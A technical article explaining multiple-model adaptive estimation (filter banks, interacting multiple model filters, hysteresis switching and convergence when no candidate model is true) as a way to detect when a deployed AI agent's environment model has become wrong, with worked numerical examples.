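# Multiple-model adaptive estimation as a detector of wrong environment models in deployed AI agents

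## The estimation problem and what it means for an environment model to be wrong

Multiple-model adaptive estimation is a control engineering method for tracking the hidden state of a system when the designer doesn't know exactly how the system behaves. The designer chooses a finite list of mathematical models, called the candidate set, and runs one estimator for each model in parallel. Each estimator predicts the next measurement, and the method weights the models by comparing their prediction errors over time. Engineers developed it in the 1960s and 1970s for aircraft, tracking and telemetry. It may also be useful for AI agents, which act on predictions too, often in settings where those predictions fail.

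A warehouse robot plans a path by predicting where each motor command will take it. Engineers build or train the robot before they deploy it, but the warehouse keeps changing afterwards. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) notes that physical systems keep changing, unlike digital text, which stays legible indefinitely, and that the failures that matter most may never occur in a fixed body of training data. An agent whose predictions are no longer accurate can keep choosing actions that would have suited the old conditions.

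Control engineers call the real system the plant. For an agent, the plant is the environment together with the agent's own body or tools, so a worn motor is part of it. The plant's state is everything about its present condition that affects its future, such as position and speed, or the contents of a disk. The agent usually sees only observations, which partly reveal the state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this with two functions. The next state depends on the current state, the action and process noise (such as a gust of wind), and the observation depends on the state and measurement noise (such as jitter in a sensor).

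An environment model, or world model, is the agent's rule for predicting the next observation from past observations and actions. "World model" is also used more loosely, and Zhu's survey covers uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators. The narrow sense is the one that matters for catching errors, because a prediction can be checked against an observation. The residual is the observation minus the prediction. Engineers also call this the innovation, and some texts reserve "residual" for the difference that remains after the estimate has been updated with the observation.

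### One cycle of a Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is the standard estimator for a plant with linear dynamics and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. If single numbers describe the state, the action and the observation, the plant is

$$x_{t} = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,u_{t-1} + w_{t-1}, \qquad y_t = c\,x_t + v_t,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the action and $y$ the observation. The process noise $w$ has variance $Q$ and the measurement noise $v$ has variance $R$. Clemson University's *Lecture Notes* give the filter's loop in matrix form. With single numbers it comes down to three steps.

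Predict. The filter carries its last estimate $\hat x_{t-1}$ forward through the model, and carries the variance $P_{t-1}$ of its own error forward too:

$$\hat x_t^- = a\,\hat x_{t-1} + b\,u_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = a^2 P_{t-1} + Q.$$

Compare. The observation arrives, and the filter computes the residual $r_t$. The variance $S_t$ is the one that the residual ought to have if the model is right:

$$r_t = y_t - c\,\hat x_t^-, \qquad S_t = c^2 P_t^- + R.$$

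Correct. The filter moves its estimate by a fraction of the residual, and the gain $K_t$ sets the fraction:

$$K_t = \frac{c\,P_t^-}{S_t}, \qquad \hat x_t = \hat x_t^- + K_t r_t, \qquad P_t = (1 - K_t c)\,P_t^-.$$

The important quantity for detecting a wrong model is $S_t$, the predicted variance of the residual, or its covariance matrix when there are several sensors. The filter can compute $S_t$ from $Q$, $R$ and the model's coefficients before the observation arrives, so each prediction comes with a measure of how large an ordinary error would be. If the model is right, the normalized squared residual, $r_t^2/S_t$, averages 1. Shimkin (2009), in *Multi-Model State Estimation*, names two common signs that a filter has gone wrong: the residuals do not match their calculated covariance, or they are not white, meaning that earlier residuals help to predict later ones.

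As an example, take a cart in a corridor, with positions in centimetres, $a=b=c=1$, $Q=1$ and $R=2$. After a few cycles the variances settle at $P^-=2$, $S=4$ and $P=1$, and the gain settles at one half. The residual then has a standard deviation of 2 cm, and fewer than one in twenty residuals should exceed 4 cm in either direction. If oil is then spilled on the floor and the cart covers only half of each commanded distance, a command of 4 cm per cycle moves it 2 cm, while the filter still predicts 4 cm. The residual averages −2 cm on the first cycle, −3 on the second and −3.5 on the third, and levels off at −4, because each correction moves the estimate only halfway to the measured position. The normalized squared residual then averages 5. The residual has to be judged relative to $S$, because for a cart with a crude sensor and $S=64$, 4 cm is only half a standard deviation.

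The same cycle applies to plants that are neither linear nor Gaussian. In Zhu's general form, the filter keeps a probability distribution over states, updates it using the transition model, and then reweights it by how probable each state makes the new observation. The Kalman filter is the case in which both steps have an exact formula. In the general case, a low predicted probability for the actual observation serves the same purpose as a large residual.

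### What changes in a "distribution shift"

Machine-learning researchers use "distribution shift" for many kinds of difference between the data an agent learned from and the data it meets later, without specifying which part of the interaction changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into the five parts that generate it: the initial state, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), the transition dynamics and the reward. By its definition, a shift occurs only if at least one of those parts changes. For example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule constantly give the agent new observations without any shift, but changing the rule to two cells per step is a shift.

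Whether an environment model is wrong is a narrower matter, and it calls for a slightly different division.

Changed dynamics are the simplest case of a wrong model. Oil on the floor changes how the cart's next state depends on its current state and the action, so the coefficient $b$ in the cart's model is now wrong.

A change in the agent's sensors or actuators also makes the model wrong, even if the corridor hasn't changed. The model predicts observations, and a misaligned camera produces different ones. A weak motor has the same effect as the oil. Wibowo and colleagues classify changes in how hardware executes a policy as changes in policy implementation, but if the plant includes the agent's body, a weak motor is a change in the plant. None of the studies they mapped tested a shift in the observation mechanism or in the policy implementation.

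When the noise changes, the central prediction can stay correct while its stated spread becomes wrong. If the variance of the cart's measurement noise rises from 2 to 8 and the filter keeps its old settings, the residuals still centre on zero, but the normalized squared residual averages 3. The model's value of $R$ is wrong, and so is the gain, which now gives too much weight to a poor sensor. Wibowo and colleagues count sensor noise as part of the observation mechanism. Filter designers have reason to treat it separately, because a wrong $R$ and a wrong $b$ affect the residuals differently and need different corrections.

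Visits to unfamiliar states are harder to classify. Suppose that the cart rolls onto a ramp, which it never did in training. Nothing in the plant has changed. Wibowo and colleagues accordingly treat such poor coverage as a data-coverage problem, not as direct evidence of a shift in dynamics. Yet a model fitted to data from flat floors may predict badly on the ramp. If it does, there is a mismatch, a difference between the model in use and the real plant, and it was there before the cart reached the ramp. An alarm on the ramp would be correct about the model, but an operator who concluded that the world had changed would be mistaken. The remedy also differs, because the agent needs data from ramps but its old data are still good.

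A change in rewards does not make the environment model wrong. If the owner now wants the cart at the other end of the corridor, the model still predicts where each command will take it as accurately as before. If the model also predicts rewards, as some learned models do, only those predictions become wrong.

Wibowo and colleagues note that a shift may happen between training and deployment or during operation. In the first case the model is wrong from the first step, while in the second an alarm's delay can be measured from the moment of the change. They also note that two changes together can cancel in what the agent observes. In their example, an agent has an accurate camera and starts on the left with probability 0.7. After the shift, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and its camera swaps the two sides. It still observes "left" with probability 0.7, so the change may stay hidden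 until the agent moves and its movements appear mirrored. They consider it an open problem to identify which part changed from the observed data.

### Which agents have a model to check

Residuals require predictions, and some agents make none.

An agent with an explicit dynamics model predicts what its possible actions would lead to and picks among them. In model predictive control, the agent plans several steps ahead, executes only the first action, and plans again after the next observation. It can compare a prediction with its outcome at every step, so obtaining residuals takes little extra computation. Some learned models predict a compressed representation of the observations. Zhu points out that an encoder which maps every history to the same constant makes such predictions perfect but useless. Small residuals in a compressed space therefore suggest that the model is accurate only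 if the encoder keeps the information that matters.

A policy-only agent, such as one trained by behaviour cloning to fit recorded demonstrations, maps its history directly to an action. It doesn't predict observations, so it produces no residual, but an engineer can run a separate environment model alongside it. The same demonstrations can train this model, because recorded observations and actions also provide examples for predicting the next observation. The attached model then monitors the plant. Its errors are weaker evidence about the policy than about the plant, because the policy may not depend on whatever the model got wrong.

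One line of theory holds that capable policies contain a model anyway. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can reach a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. For a transition of probability $p$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where $n$ is the largest number of successive sub-goals and $\delta$ bounds how far the agent falls short of the best possible one. By this formula, an agent that reaches goals of up to 101 sub-goals at least half as often as the best possible agent determines a fifty-fifty transition to within 0.1. The proof assumes a deterministic agent in a finite, fully observed environment whose transition probabilities stay fixed. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability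 and Stochasticity*, extended the result to randomized agents and partly observed environments.

The theorem is of limited use as a source of residuals. Recovering the model requires giving the policy many artificial either-or goals, and the proof does not require the agent to issue predictions while it works. The recovered model's relative error can also be very large for rare transitions, which include many faults. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the agent is competent in its current environment, and a change in the environment may remove that competence.

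Language-model agents fall in between. Their transcripts are sequences of actions and observations in text, so a model that learns to predict the next token learns, as Zhu observes, both which action comes next and which observation follows it. The environment model is therefore implicit in the network that chooses the actions. Zhu adds that ordinary language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long horizons. Developers have also trained separate models to predict observations. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language world model that generates the next observation as text from the history and the agent's current action. It covers seven domains, including web search and the terminal.

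Predicted text can't be subtracted from observed text, so some measure of surprise has to replace the residual. Text output can also omit changes in the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state and may print nothing informative. A model that didn't register the deletion could predict the empty output correctly and make a wrong prediction only later, when the agent tried to open the file.

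### Where the filter bank came from

The idea of running several filters at once goes back to David Magill's Stanford report *Optimal Adaptive Estimation of Sampled Stochastic Processes* (1963) and the journal paper of the same title (1965). Magill pictured a switch that connects at random to one of several known processes and stays there. The observer sees the output but doesn't know the switch's position. Magill showed that the estimate with the smallest mean-square error is the sum of the individual filters' estimates, each weighted by the probability, given the data so far, that its process is the true one. That weight is called the model probability, and the set of parallel filters is called the filter bank. Magill's examples included a space probe whose transmitter may have failed, targets that may be aircraft or missiles, and an enemy who may be jamming the signal. In the jamming example,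 the adaptive filter had a much smaller steady-state error than a conventional filter designed for no jamming, although the assumed chance of jamming was only one in eleven.

Lainiotis (1971) and Athans and Chang (1976) extended the theory. *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft* (Athans, Castanon and colleagues, 1977) summarizes the best-known early application, a control system for a jet that NASA used to test digital fly-by-wire control. The 1975 conference version, by Athans, Greene and colleagues, explains why the system needed a bank of models. The jet's dynamics changed drastically across sixteen flight conditions, and the design rules excluded sensors for airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. The controller therefore had to infer the flight condition from the residuals of Kalman filters, one for each flight condition in the bank, at eight measurements a second. The conference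 paper also acknowledges that the real aircraft never exactly matches any of the models, so the weights are not truly probabilities.

Tracking adopted the same structure, with a model for each manoeuvre a target might make. Aguiar's *Multiple-Model Adaptive Estimators* lists later uses in fault detection, including Menke and Maybeck's 1995 work on sensor and actuator failures in an F-16. It also lists a 1998 study of jamming and spoofing in satellite-aided navigation, which is close to Magill's own example. Aguiar regards the applications as a great success but the available theory as very limited.

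In applications of this kind, engineers can list the possible flight conditions, manoeuvres and failures in advance. An agent deployed in a warehouse or on a computer network will meet changes that nobody listed. A filter bank's weights always add up to one, so a candidate can have the largest weight even when all of them predict badly. The weights therefore show which candidate predicts best, but not whether any of them predicts well enough. Can we use the bank's residuals to detect that a deployed agent's environment model has become wrong, even when the plant matches none of the candidates?

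## How a bank of filters weighs and switches among candidate models

A filter bank converts residuals into weights with Bayes' rule. Let $p_k(t-1)$ be the model probability of candidate $k$ before observation $y_t$ arrives, and let $f_k(y_t)$ be the probability density that candidate $k$'s filter gave in advance to the value that then appeared. The chance that candidate $k$ is the real plant and also produces $y_t$ is proportional to the product of the two. These products don't add up to one, so the bank divides each of them by their total:

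$$p_k(t) = \frac{f_k(y_t)\,p_k(t-1)}{\sum_j f_j(y_t)\,p_j(t-1)}.$$

In a Kalman filter, $f_k$ is a Gaussian curve centred on the prediction, with the variance $S_k$ that the filter expects of its residual $r_k$:

$$f_k(y_t) = \beta_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{r_k^2}{2S_k}\right), \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S_k}}.$$

Hassani, Pascoal and colleagues use the recursion in this form in *Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation for Open Loop Unstable Plants*. Sallberg's 2007 dissertation, *Sampled-Data Kalman Filtering and Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation*, explains the recursion's terms and collects many of the adjustments engineers have made to it in practice.

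The old weight $p_k(t-1)$ carries all the earlier evidence. The exponential contains half the normalized squared residual, so a residual of two predicted standard deviations multiplies the weight by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, before rescaling. The factor $\beta_k$ is the height of the Gaussian curve. It is larger for a filter that predicts small residuals, because a narrow curve with an area of one has to be tall. The denominator is the same for every candidate and, as Sallberg points out, is the density that the whole bank assigned to the observation. If every filter predicts badly, the denominator is tiny, but dividing by it removes that information from the weights.

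The recursion also assumes that one of the candidates is the real plant and will remain so.

In a simple example, the plant is a constant $\theta$ that a sensor reads with Gaussian noise of variance 1, so $y = \theta + \text{noise}$. The candidates are $\theta=0$, $\theta=1$ and $\theta=2$, with equal starting weights. Each filter predicts its own $\theta$, and all three have $S=1$, so $\beta$ cancels. If the first reading is 1.3, the residuals are 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7, and the exponentials are 0.43, 0.96 and 0.78. Dividing the exponentials by their sum gives the first row of updated weights below.

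| After reading | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ | $\theta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 1.2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

The same three readings in any other order would give the same last row.

### Blending the estimates or choosing one model

The bank can now output either a weighted average of the candidates' estimates, which here is $0.14\times0 + 0.69\times1 + 0.17\times2$, or about 1.03, or the estimate of the most probable candidate, which is 1. Magill showed that the average has the smaller expected squared error if the weights are correct. The average also changes smoothly, whereas the selected estimate jumps whenever a different candidate becomes the most probable. Sallberg adds that averaging can interpolate when the true parameter lies between two candidates, and recommends placing candidates so that they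 surround it. The two estimates differ little in a well-spaced bank.

They differ most when the weight is split between distant candidates. With half the weight on $\theta=0$ and half on $\theta=2$, the average is 1, a value that the bank has all but ruled out. The variance of the blended estimate gives some warning of this, because the correct formula adds the disagreement between the filters to their own variances:

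$$P = \sum_k p_k\left[P_k + (\hat x_k - \hat x)^2\right].$$

An agent that plans with the average and ignores $P$ may choose an action that suits neither possibility.

### Why a static bank is slow to switch

Suppose that $\theta$ really is 1 for 100 readings and then changes to 2. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two weights, make the delay easy to calculate, because Bayes' rule simply adds to them at each step. For $\theta=1$ against $\theta=2$, a reading $y$ adds

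$$\frac{(y-2)^2-(y-1)^2}{2} = 1.5 - y.$$

While readings average 1, the log-odds against $\theta=2$ grow by 0.5 per step. After 100 steps they are about 50, and the weight of $\theta=2$ is around $2\times10^{-22}$. When the readings start to average 2, the log-odds fall by 0.5 per step, so the two candidates take about another 100 steps to reach equal weight. An agent that had worked normally for a month might need a month of contrary evidence. Greene (1978), in *An Analysis of the Multiple Model Adaptive Control Algorithm*, attributes this delay to the equal weight that the recursion gives to all past data.

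Rounding can make the delay permanent. Once a computer rounds a weight to exactly zero, multiplication can never raise it again, which engineers call lock-out. In simulations, Greene saw weights change by as much as 50 orders of magnitude within a step or two. Greene recommends storing the log-odds and computing the weights from them when needed, which prevents lock-out but doesn't remove the delay.

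The usual fix for both is a probability floor. If a weight would fall below some small value, the bank sets it to that value and rescales the rest. Greene shows that a floor is equivalent to a cap on the log-odds. With a floor of 0.001 in the three-candidate example, the leader can hold at most 0.998, so the log-odds can't exceed $\ln 998$, or about 6.9. At 0.5 per step, the reversal takes about 14 steps, no matter how long $\theta$ had been 1.

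A higher floor makes reversals faster but allows more mistaken ones. While $\theta=1$ is true, the likelihood ratio in favour of $\theta=2$ has an average of 1, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 998 is at most 1 in 998. This also limits the chance that $\theta=2$, starting from its floor, overtakes $\theta=1$ before it falls back. With a floor of 0.05, the reversal takes only about 6 steps, but the limit rises to 1 in 18. A floor of one third would fix all three weights permanently. Floored candidates also still count in the blended estimate, which is a problem in large banks. With 50 candidates and a floor of 0.01, nearly half the weight goes to rejected models. Sallberg suggests leaving such candidates out of the average.

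Other adjustments involve similar trade-offs. Greene describes a finite-memory version that uses only recent data. With the last 20 readings, the example reverses about 10 steps after the change, but noise puts $\theta=2$ ahead about 1.3% of the time even when $\theta$ stays at 1. Some designers instead replace the ½ in the exponent with a larger number. Doubling it halves the time needed to reverse from the 0.001 floor, to 7 steps, but raises the limit on the probability of a mistaken reversal from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 32. Sallberg reports the same pattern in failure-detection work, with quicker convergence but more fluctuation and more false alarms.

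Cautious tuning, by contrast, makes the candidates in a bank harder to tell apart. Designers often set a filter to assume more noise than there is, which makes a single filter more tolerant of an imperfect model. If all three filters assumed a noise variance of 4 rather than 1, each reading would move the log-odds by only 0.125 on average, and the reversal from the 0.001 floor would take about 55 steps.

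### The interacting multiple model filter

A floor on each candidate's probability works, but it doesn't model how the plant changes. The alternative is to include switching in the model. Let $\Pi_{ij}$ be the probability that a plant matching candidate $i$ at one step matches candidate $j$ at the next, regardless of which candidates it matched earlier. The sequence of active candidates is then a Markov chain.

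An exact Bayesian estimate for such a plant soon becomes unmanageable, because each possible history of switches needs its own filter, and three candidates have 59,049 histories after ten steps. Practical methods merge histories that differ only in the distant past, and they vary in when they merge. Shimkin compares two older schemes. One starts every filter from the same fused estimate, which takes little computation but discards what distinguishes the candidates. The other runs a filter for every pair of previous and current candidates, nine for a bank of three, and merges the results afterwards. *The interacting multiple model algorithm for systems with Markovian switching coefficients* (Blom and Bar-Shalom, 1988) introduced the interacting multiple model filter, which merges before filtering. It needs only one filter per candidate but gives each a different starting point.

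*Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos, 2025) describes the full cycle. To illustrate each step with the cart in the corridor, suppose one candidate model describes a dry floor and the other an oily one, the chance of a change is 0.01 per cycle in either direction, and the current weights are 0.999 for dry and 0.001 for oily.

The cycle begins with the Markov switching. Before looking at the new observation, the bank works out how probable each candidate has become, given that the plant may just have changed:

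$$c_j = \sum_i \Pi_{ij}\,p_i(t-1).$$

The oily candidate rises from 0.001 to about 0.011.

Mixing comes next, and it gives each filter a new starting estimate. If the floor is oily now, it was probably dry a moment ago, so the oily filter should start mostly from the dry filter's estimate. The mixing weights and the mixed start are

$$p_{i|j} = \frac{\Pi_{ij}\,p_i(t-1)}{c_j}, \qquad \hat x_j^{0} = \sum_i p_{i|j}\,\hat x_i,$$

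and the variance includes the disagreement between the filters, as in blending. With these numbers the oily filter takes 91% of its start from the dry filter. The dry filter keeps practically all of its own estimate.

Each filter then runs one ordinary Kalman cycle from its mixed start and produces a residual. The bank reweights the candidates by Bayes' rule as before, except that $c_j$ takes the place of the old weight:

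$$p_j(t) = \frac{f_j(y_t)\,c_j}{\sum_l f_l(y_t)\,c_l}.$$

The last step, fusion, averages the filters' estimates using these new weights. The fused estimate is only an output, and the next cycle starts from the filters' separate estimates.

This affects the weights in much the same way as a probability floor. In the example with three values of $\theta$, the filters have no state to mix, so only the switching matters. If the chance of moving to each of the other candidates is 0.001 per step and the readings equal their averages, $\theta=2$ overtakes about 12 steps after the change, compared with 14 for a probability floor of 0.001. Raising the chance to 0.01 shortens the 12 steps to 7. The advantage of a switching chance is that an engineer can estimate it from how often a floor gets oily, whereas a probability floor has to be tuned by trial and error.

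Mixing matters more when the filters carry a state. In a static bank on a dry floor, the oily filter keeps predicting 2 cm of movement when the cart moves 4 cm. With a gain of one half, its position estimate settles a harmless 2 cm behind. With a gain of 0.05, which suits a much noisier sensor or a smoother floor, it would settle 38 cm behind. If oil were then spilled, the oily filter would have the right model but the wrong position, and its residuals would be larger than the dry filter's for the first 13 cycles. A probability floor doesn't help. Sallberg describes a repair that restarts a diverging filter from the blended estimate of the others once its normalized squared residual passes a threshold. Mixing does something similar at every cycle, without a threshold.

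Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom, in *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking for Air Traffic Control*, stress that the mixing equations are exact, while Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos say that the filter as a whole isn't optimal even for linear plants. These claims can both be true because mixing several Gaussians produces a distribution that is no longer Gaussian, which each Kalman filter then treats as a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance. If no switching is possible, the method reduces to the static bank.

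The approximation has worked well in practice. Blom and colleagues recall that people at the Dutch aerospace laboratory where the work began at first thought it esoteric, but changed their minds when a tracker with four modes of flight (steady motion, speed change, left turn and right turn) performed well on live radar data. A European air traffic tracking system built around the method now operates in 43 states.

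The main weakness of the interacting multiple model filter is its fixed table of probabilities for switching between modes. Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos give the example of a car that mostly goes straight on one stretch of road and mostly turns on another, so that no fixed table suits both. They replaced the table with a recurrent neural network that infers the current mode from past observations, and used a second network to compute the filter gains. Their method outperformed the interacting multiple model filter in simulated tracking tests, but both methods need the list of modes in advance.

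### Hysteresis in switching controllers

When an agent acts on the bank's output, the weights affect the data. A change in the leading model changes the control action, and the resulting observations may restore the old leader. Greene reports that this happened in the F-8 project, where the real aircraft matched none of the models and the probabilities often swung rapidly back and forth between two of them. The designers added low-pass filters to slow the weights, but Greene found that when no model matches the plant, this smoothing may at best change nothing and at worst destabilize the system.

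*Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) analyses a different approach, in which a supervisor switches between whole controllers. The supervisor keeps a running total of squared prediction errors for each candidate model, called a monitoring signal, and uses the controller designed for the candidate with the smallest total. Each total weights an error of age $\tau$ by $e^{-2\lambda\tau}$, so older errors count less.

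One way to prevent rapid switching is a dwell time, a fixed minimum wait between switches. But the plant may get out of control during the wait, and some nonlinear plants can diverge to infinity in a finite time. Hysteresis requires a margin instead of a fixed wait. The supervisor changes controllers only when the current candidate's signal reaches $(1+h)$ times the smallest one, where $h$ is a positive constant. Earlier versions required a fixed difference rather than a ratio, so the right margin depended on the size of the errors.

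If one candidate matches the plant exactly and there is no noise, switching stops after a finite time. With bounded noise it may go on forever, but Hespanha and colleagues prove that, apart from an initial allowance of switches, the average time between them is at least

$$\frac{\log(1+h)}{2\lambda m}$$

for $m$ candidate controllers. A larger margin or a longer memory therefore gives calmer switching.

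Both also delay necessary switches. In the example with three values of $\theta$, the squared errors average 1 for the true value and 2 for its neighbour. With a discount of 5% per step, the monitoring signals cross about 14 steps after the change from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=2$. With $h=0.5$, the supervisor waits until about step 32. With $h$ above 1, it would stay with $\theta=1$ indefinitely unless noise happened to trigger a switch, because the ratio of the two signals never averages more than 2. Using hysteresis thus assumes that a change too small to produce the required ratio is also too small to need a different controller. That may be reasonable for control, where a controller usually tolerates some error in its model, but it is less suitable for an alarm.

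### β dominance

In the example with $\theta$, all the filters had the same predicted residual variance $S_k$. When the variances differ, the factor $\beta_k$ can determine which filter gains weight. If the normalized squared residuals of all the candidates are about equal, the exponentials are about equal too, and the weight moves to whichever filter has the smallest $S_k$. With several sensors, the determinant of the residual covariance matrix replaces $S_k$. Sallberg credits Athans's group with discovering this "β dominance" and calls the resulting answers "totally useless."

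Failure detection is particularly prone to this. The usual way to model a dead sensor is to set its coefficient $c$ to zero, so the filter predicts only sensor noise. For the cart this gives $S=R=2$, compared with $S=4$ for the candidate with a working sensor. If the cart is parked at the zero mark of the corridor and its sensor works, the readings scatter around zero with variance 2. The dead-sensor candidate's normalized squared residual then averages 1, and the working-sensor candidate's averages 0.67, because its filter allows for movement that isn't happening. The exponentials therefore favour the working sensor by 0.17 per cycle in log-odds, but the $\beta$ factors favour the dead one by $\tfrac12\ln 2$, or 0.35. After 20 cycles the average log-odds correspond to 36 to 1 that the sensor is dead.

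Peter Maybeck, who supervised Sallberg's dissertation, and several collaborators dropped $\beta_k$ from the update. For the parked cart, this reverses the result, and after the same 20 cycles the odds are about 28 to 1 in favor of a working sensor. Menke and Maybeck likewise report in *Sensor/Actuator Failure Detection in the Vista F-16 by Multiple Model Adaptive Estimation* that a modified Bayesian weighting improved a bank that had to recognize complete and partial failures, singly and in pairs. Sallberg also describes a check that keeps the formula unchanged and uses each sensor's own normalized squared residual. If a sensor has failed, this residual should be large in every filter except the one built for that failure.

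Without $\beta_k$, the area under $f_k$ is no longer one, so $f_k$ isn't a probability density. The weights still add up to one because of the denominator, but they are no longer the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. With the parked cart, the fault was in one of the candidate models, not in Bayes' rule. Readings that scatter around zero with variance 2 are exactly what a dead sensor would produce, and the other candidate's model wrongly assumed that the cart would move.

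The factor $\beta_k$ is also needed to penalize vague predictions. If we add a fourth candidate to the $\theta$ example, with $\theta=1$ again but a noise variance of 100, its normalized squared residual averages only 0.01 when the true $\theta$ is 1, because it assumes such a large error variance. With $\beta_k$ included, the log-odds of the accurate candidate over the vague one rise by about 1.8 per step. Without $\beta_k$, they fall by about 0.5 per step, and the vague candidate leads by 140 to 1 after ten readings. Omitting $\beta_k$ is therefore defensible when the candidates differ in their dynamics or sensors and the differences in $S_k$ are a side effect. It fails when the candidates differ in their assumed noise levels, as they must if the bank is to detect a sensor that has become noisier.

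## What the model probabilities do when no candidate is true

The model probabilities are correct only if one of the candidates is the real plant, which is rarely true for an agent deployed outside a simulation. When none of them is, the probability still has to go to some candidate.

The true model can lie outside the candidate set in three ways. In the cart's bank, which has dry-floor and oily-floor candidates, it can lie between the two, as when a thin film of oil might let the cart cover three quarters of the distance. It can lie beyond their range, as when a wheel jams and the cart doesn't move. It can also have a different structure, as when the floor slopes and the cart rolls back 1 cm per cycle even without a command. Neither candidate has a term for rolling, and no value of $b$ can replace it. A designer can prepare for the thin film by adding candidates between the existing ones,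 and for the jammed wheel by widening the range, but the slope requires a model with a rolling term.

Statisticians draw similar distinctions. As *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) explains, Bernardo and Smith (1994) called a problem M-closed if one of the listed models is true, although nobody knows which. In an M-complete problem, the true model is missing from the list, but the statistician has a fuller model in mind and uses the listed ones because they are easier to compute or explain. In an M-open problem, the true model is missing and nobody can write it down, for lack of time, expertise or computing power. The recursion for the model probabilities treats every problem as M-closed. An engineer who tests a bank on a simulated plant that matches none of the candidates has an M-complete problem, while an agent in a real warehouse has an M-open one.

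*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) proposes interpreting a model probability more modestly, as the probability that the model is the most useful one in the set. A value close to one then means only that the model "seems less useless than the rest."

### Convergence to the closest candidate

Baram (1976), who was interested in identifying an aircraft's dynamics during flight, argued in *Information, Consistent Estimation and Dynamic System Identification* that a list of models written in advance will usually lack the true one, even though Bayesian methods assume the list contains it. In *An information theoretic approach to dynamical systems modeling and identification*, Baram and Sandell (1978) showed that the procedure still converges when the true model is missing, and that the weight goes to the candidate closest to the real plant in an information-theoretic sense.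 Hassani and colleagues later extended the result to unstable plants with a stabilizing controller in the loop.

Each reading changes the log-odds of one candidate over another by the difference between the log-densities their filters assigned to that reading. The long-run outcome therefore depends on each candidate's average log-density.

The first premise is that every filter's residuals are stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that their statistical properties don't change over time. Ergodic means that averages over one long run equal averages over all possible runs. For Gaussian filters with one sensor, the average log-density then converges to $-\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \Gamma_k$, where

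$$\Gamma_k = \tfrac12\log S_k + \tfrac12\,\frac{S_k^*}{S_k}.$$

Here $S_k$ is the predicted residual variance, as before, and $S_k^*$ is the average squared residual that filter $k$ produces on the real plant. Because $S_k^*$ is a second moment rather than a variance, it includes the square of any constant bias in the residuals. With several sensors, the score becomes $\tfrac12\log|S_k| + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(S_k^{-1}S_k^*)$. Baram's version is twice as large, so the ranking is the same.

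The ratio $S_k^*/S_k$ is the candidate's average normalized squared residual, so the second term penalizes errors that are larger than predicted. The first term is the factor $\beta_k$ in logarithmic form and penalizes vague predictions. For the vague candidate in the previous section, $\Gamma$ is about 2.3, compared with 0.5 for the accurate one.

The second premise is that one candidate, $j$, has a lower $\Gamma$ than all the others. Its log-odds over any other candidate $k$ then grow by an average of $\Gamma_k-\Gamma_j$ per reading. This growth has no limit, so the weight of $j$ tends to one even if $\Gamma_j$ is large.

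The inequality has to be strict to guarantee convergence. Hassani and colleagues state their theorem with "greater than or equal to", but if two candidates tie, their log-odds change by zero on average, and a sum of such terms need not go to infinity in either direction. Baram's lemma distinguishes the two conditions, with the strict inequality sufficient for convergence and the non-strict one only necessary.

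The score is closely related to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution substitutes for another. Here it is the average, over data from the real plant, of the log-density that an exact model would give each observation minus the log-density that the candidate gives it. Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli (2016), in *Simultaneous Mode, Input and State Estimation for Switched Linear Stochastic Systems*, derive the formula for a filter bank. With one sensor and no unknown inputs it reduces to

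$$D_k = \Gamma_k - \Gamma_{\text{true}}, \qquad \Gamma_{\text{true}} = \tfrac12\log S_{\text{true}} + \tfrac12,$$

where $S_{\text{true}}$ is the residual variance of a filter that uses the exact model. Since $\Gamma_{\text{true}}$ is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the lowest $\Gamma$ also has the lowest divergence. This is the closest candidate. The weights depend only on differences between the candidates' scores, and $\Gamma_{\text{true}}$ cancels from those differences. The weights therefore identify the closest candidate but contain no information about how close it is.

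Yong and colleagues prove the convergence for filters that also have to estimate unknown inputs. In their example, an automated car at a crossing has to work out whether the other driver is inattentive, malicious or cautious. If the real driver matches none of these descriptions but one is uniquely closest, their theorem implies that the probability of that description converges to one almost surely (with probability one). They note that the estimates of the state and the inputs may then be biased.

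A working agent only partly meets the first premise. Baram derives ergodic residuals for stable, observable models with a steady noise input. Yong and colleagues give a sufficient condition that requires all inputs to fall to zero after a finite time, which an agent that keeps acting doesn't satisfy. Hassani and colleagues allow continuing inputs, but only from a fixed linear controller that stabilizes the plant for every parameter value under consideration. An agent that changes its behaviour whenever the leading candidate changes is not a fixed controller. The theorem is therefore a good guide to the weights on the agent's candidate models only during periods when its behaviour and the plant both stay the same.

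Yong and colleagues show that in the interacting multiple model filter, the comparison between candidates depends on the assumed switching probabilities as well as the divergences. If the designer chooses the switching probabilities badly, the filter can favour a wrong candidate even when the true one is in the set.

### High confidence in a poor candidate

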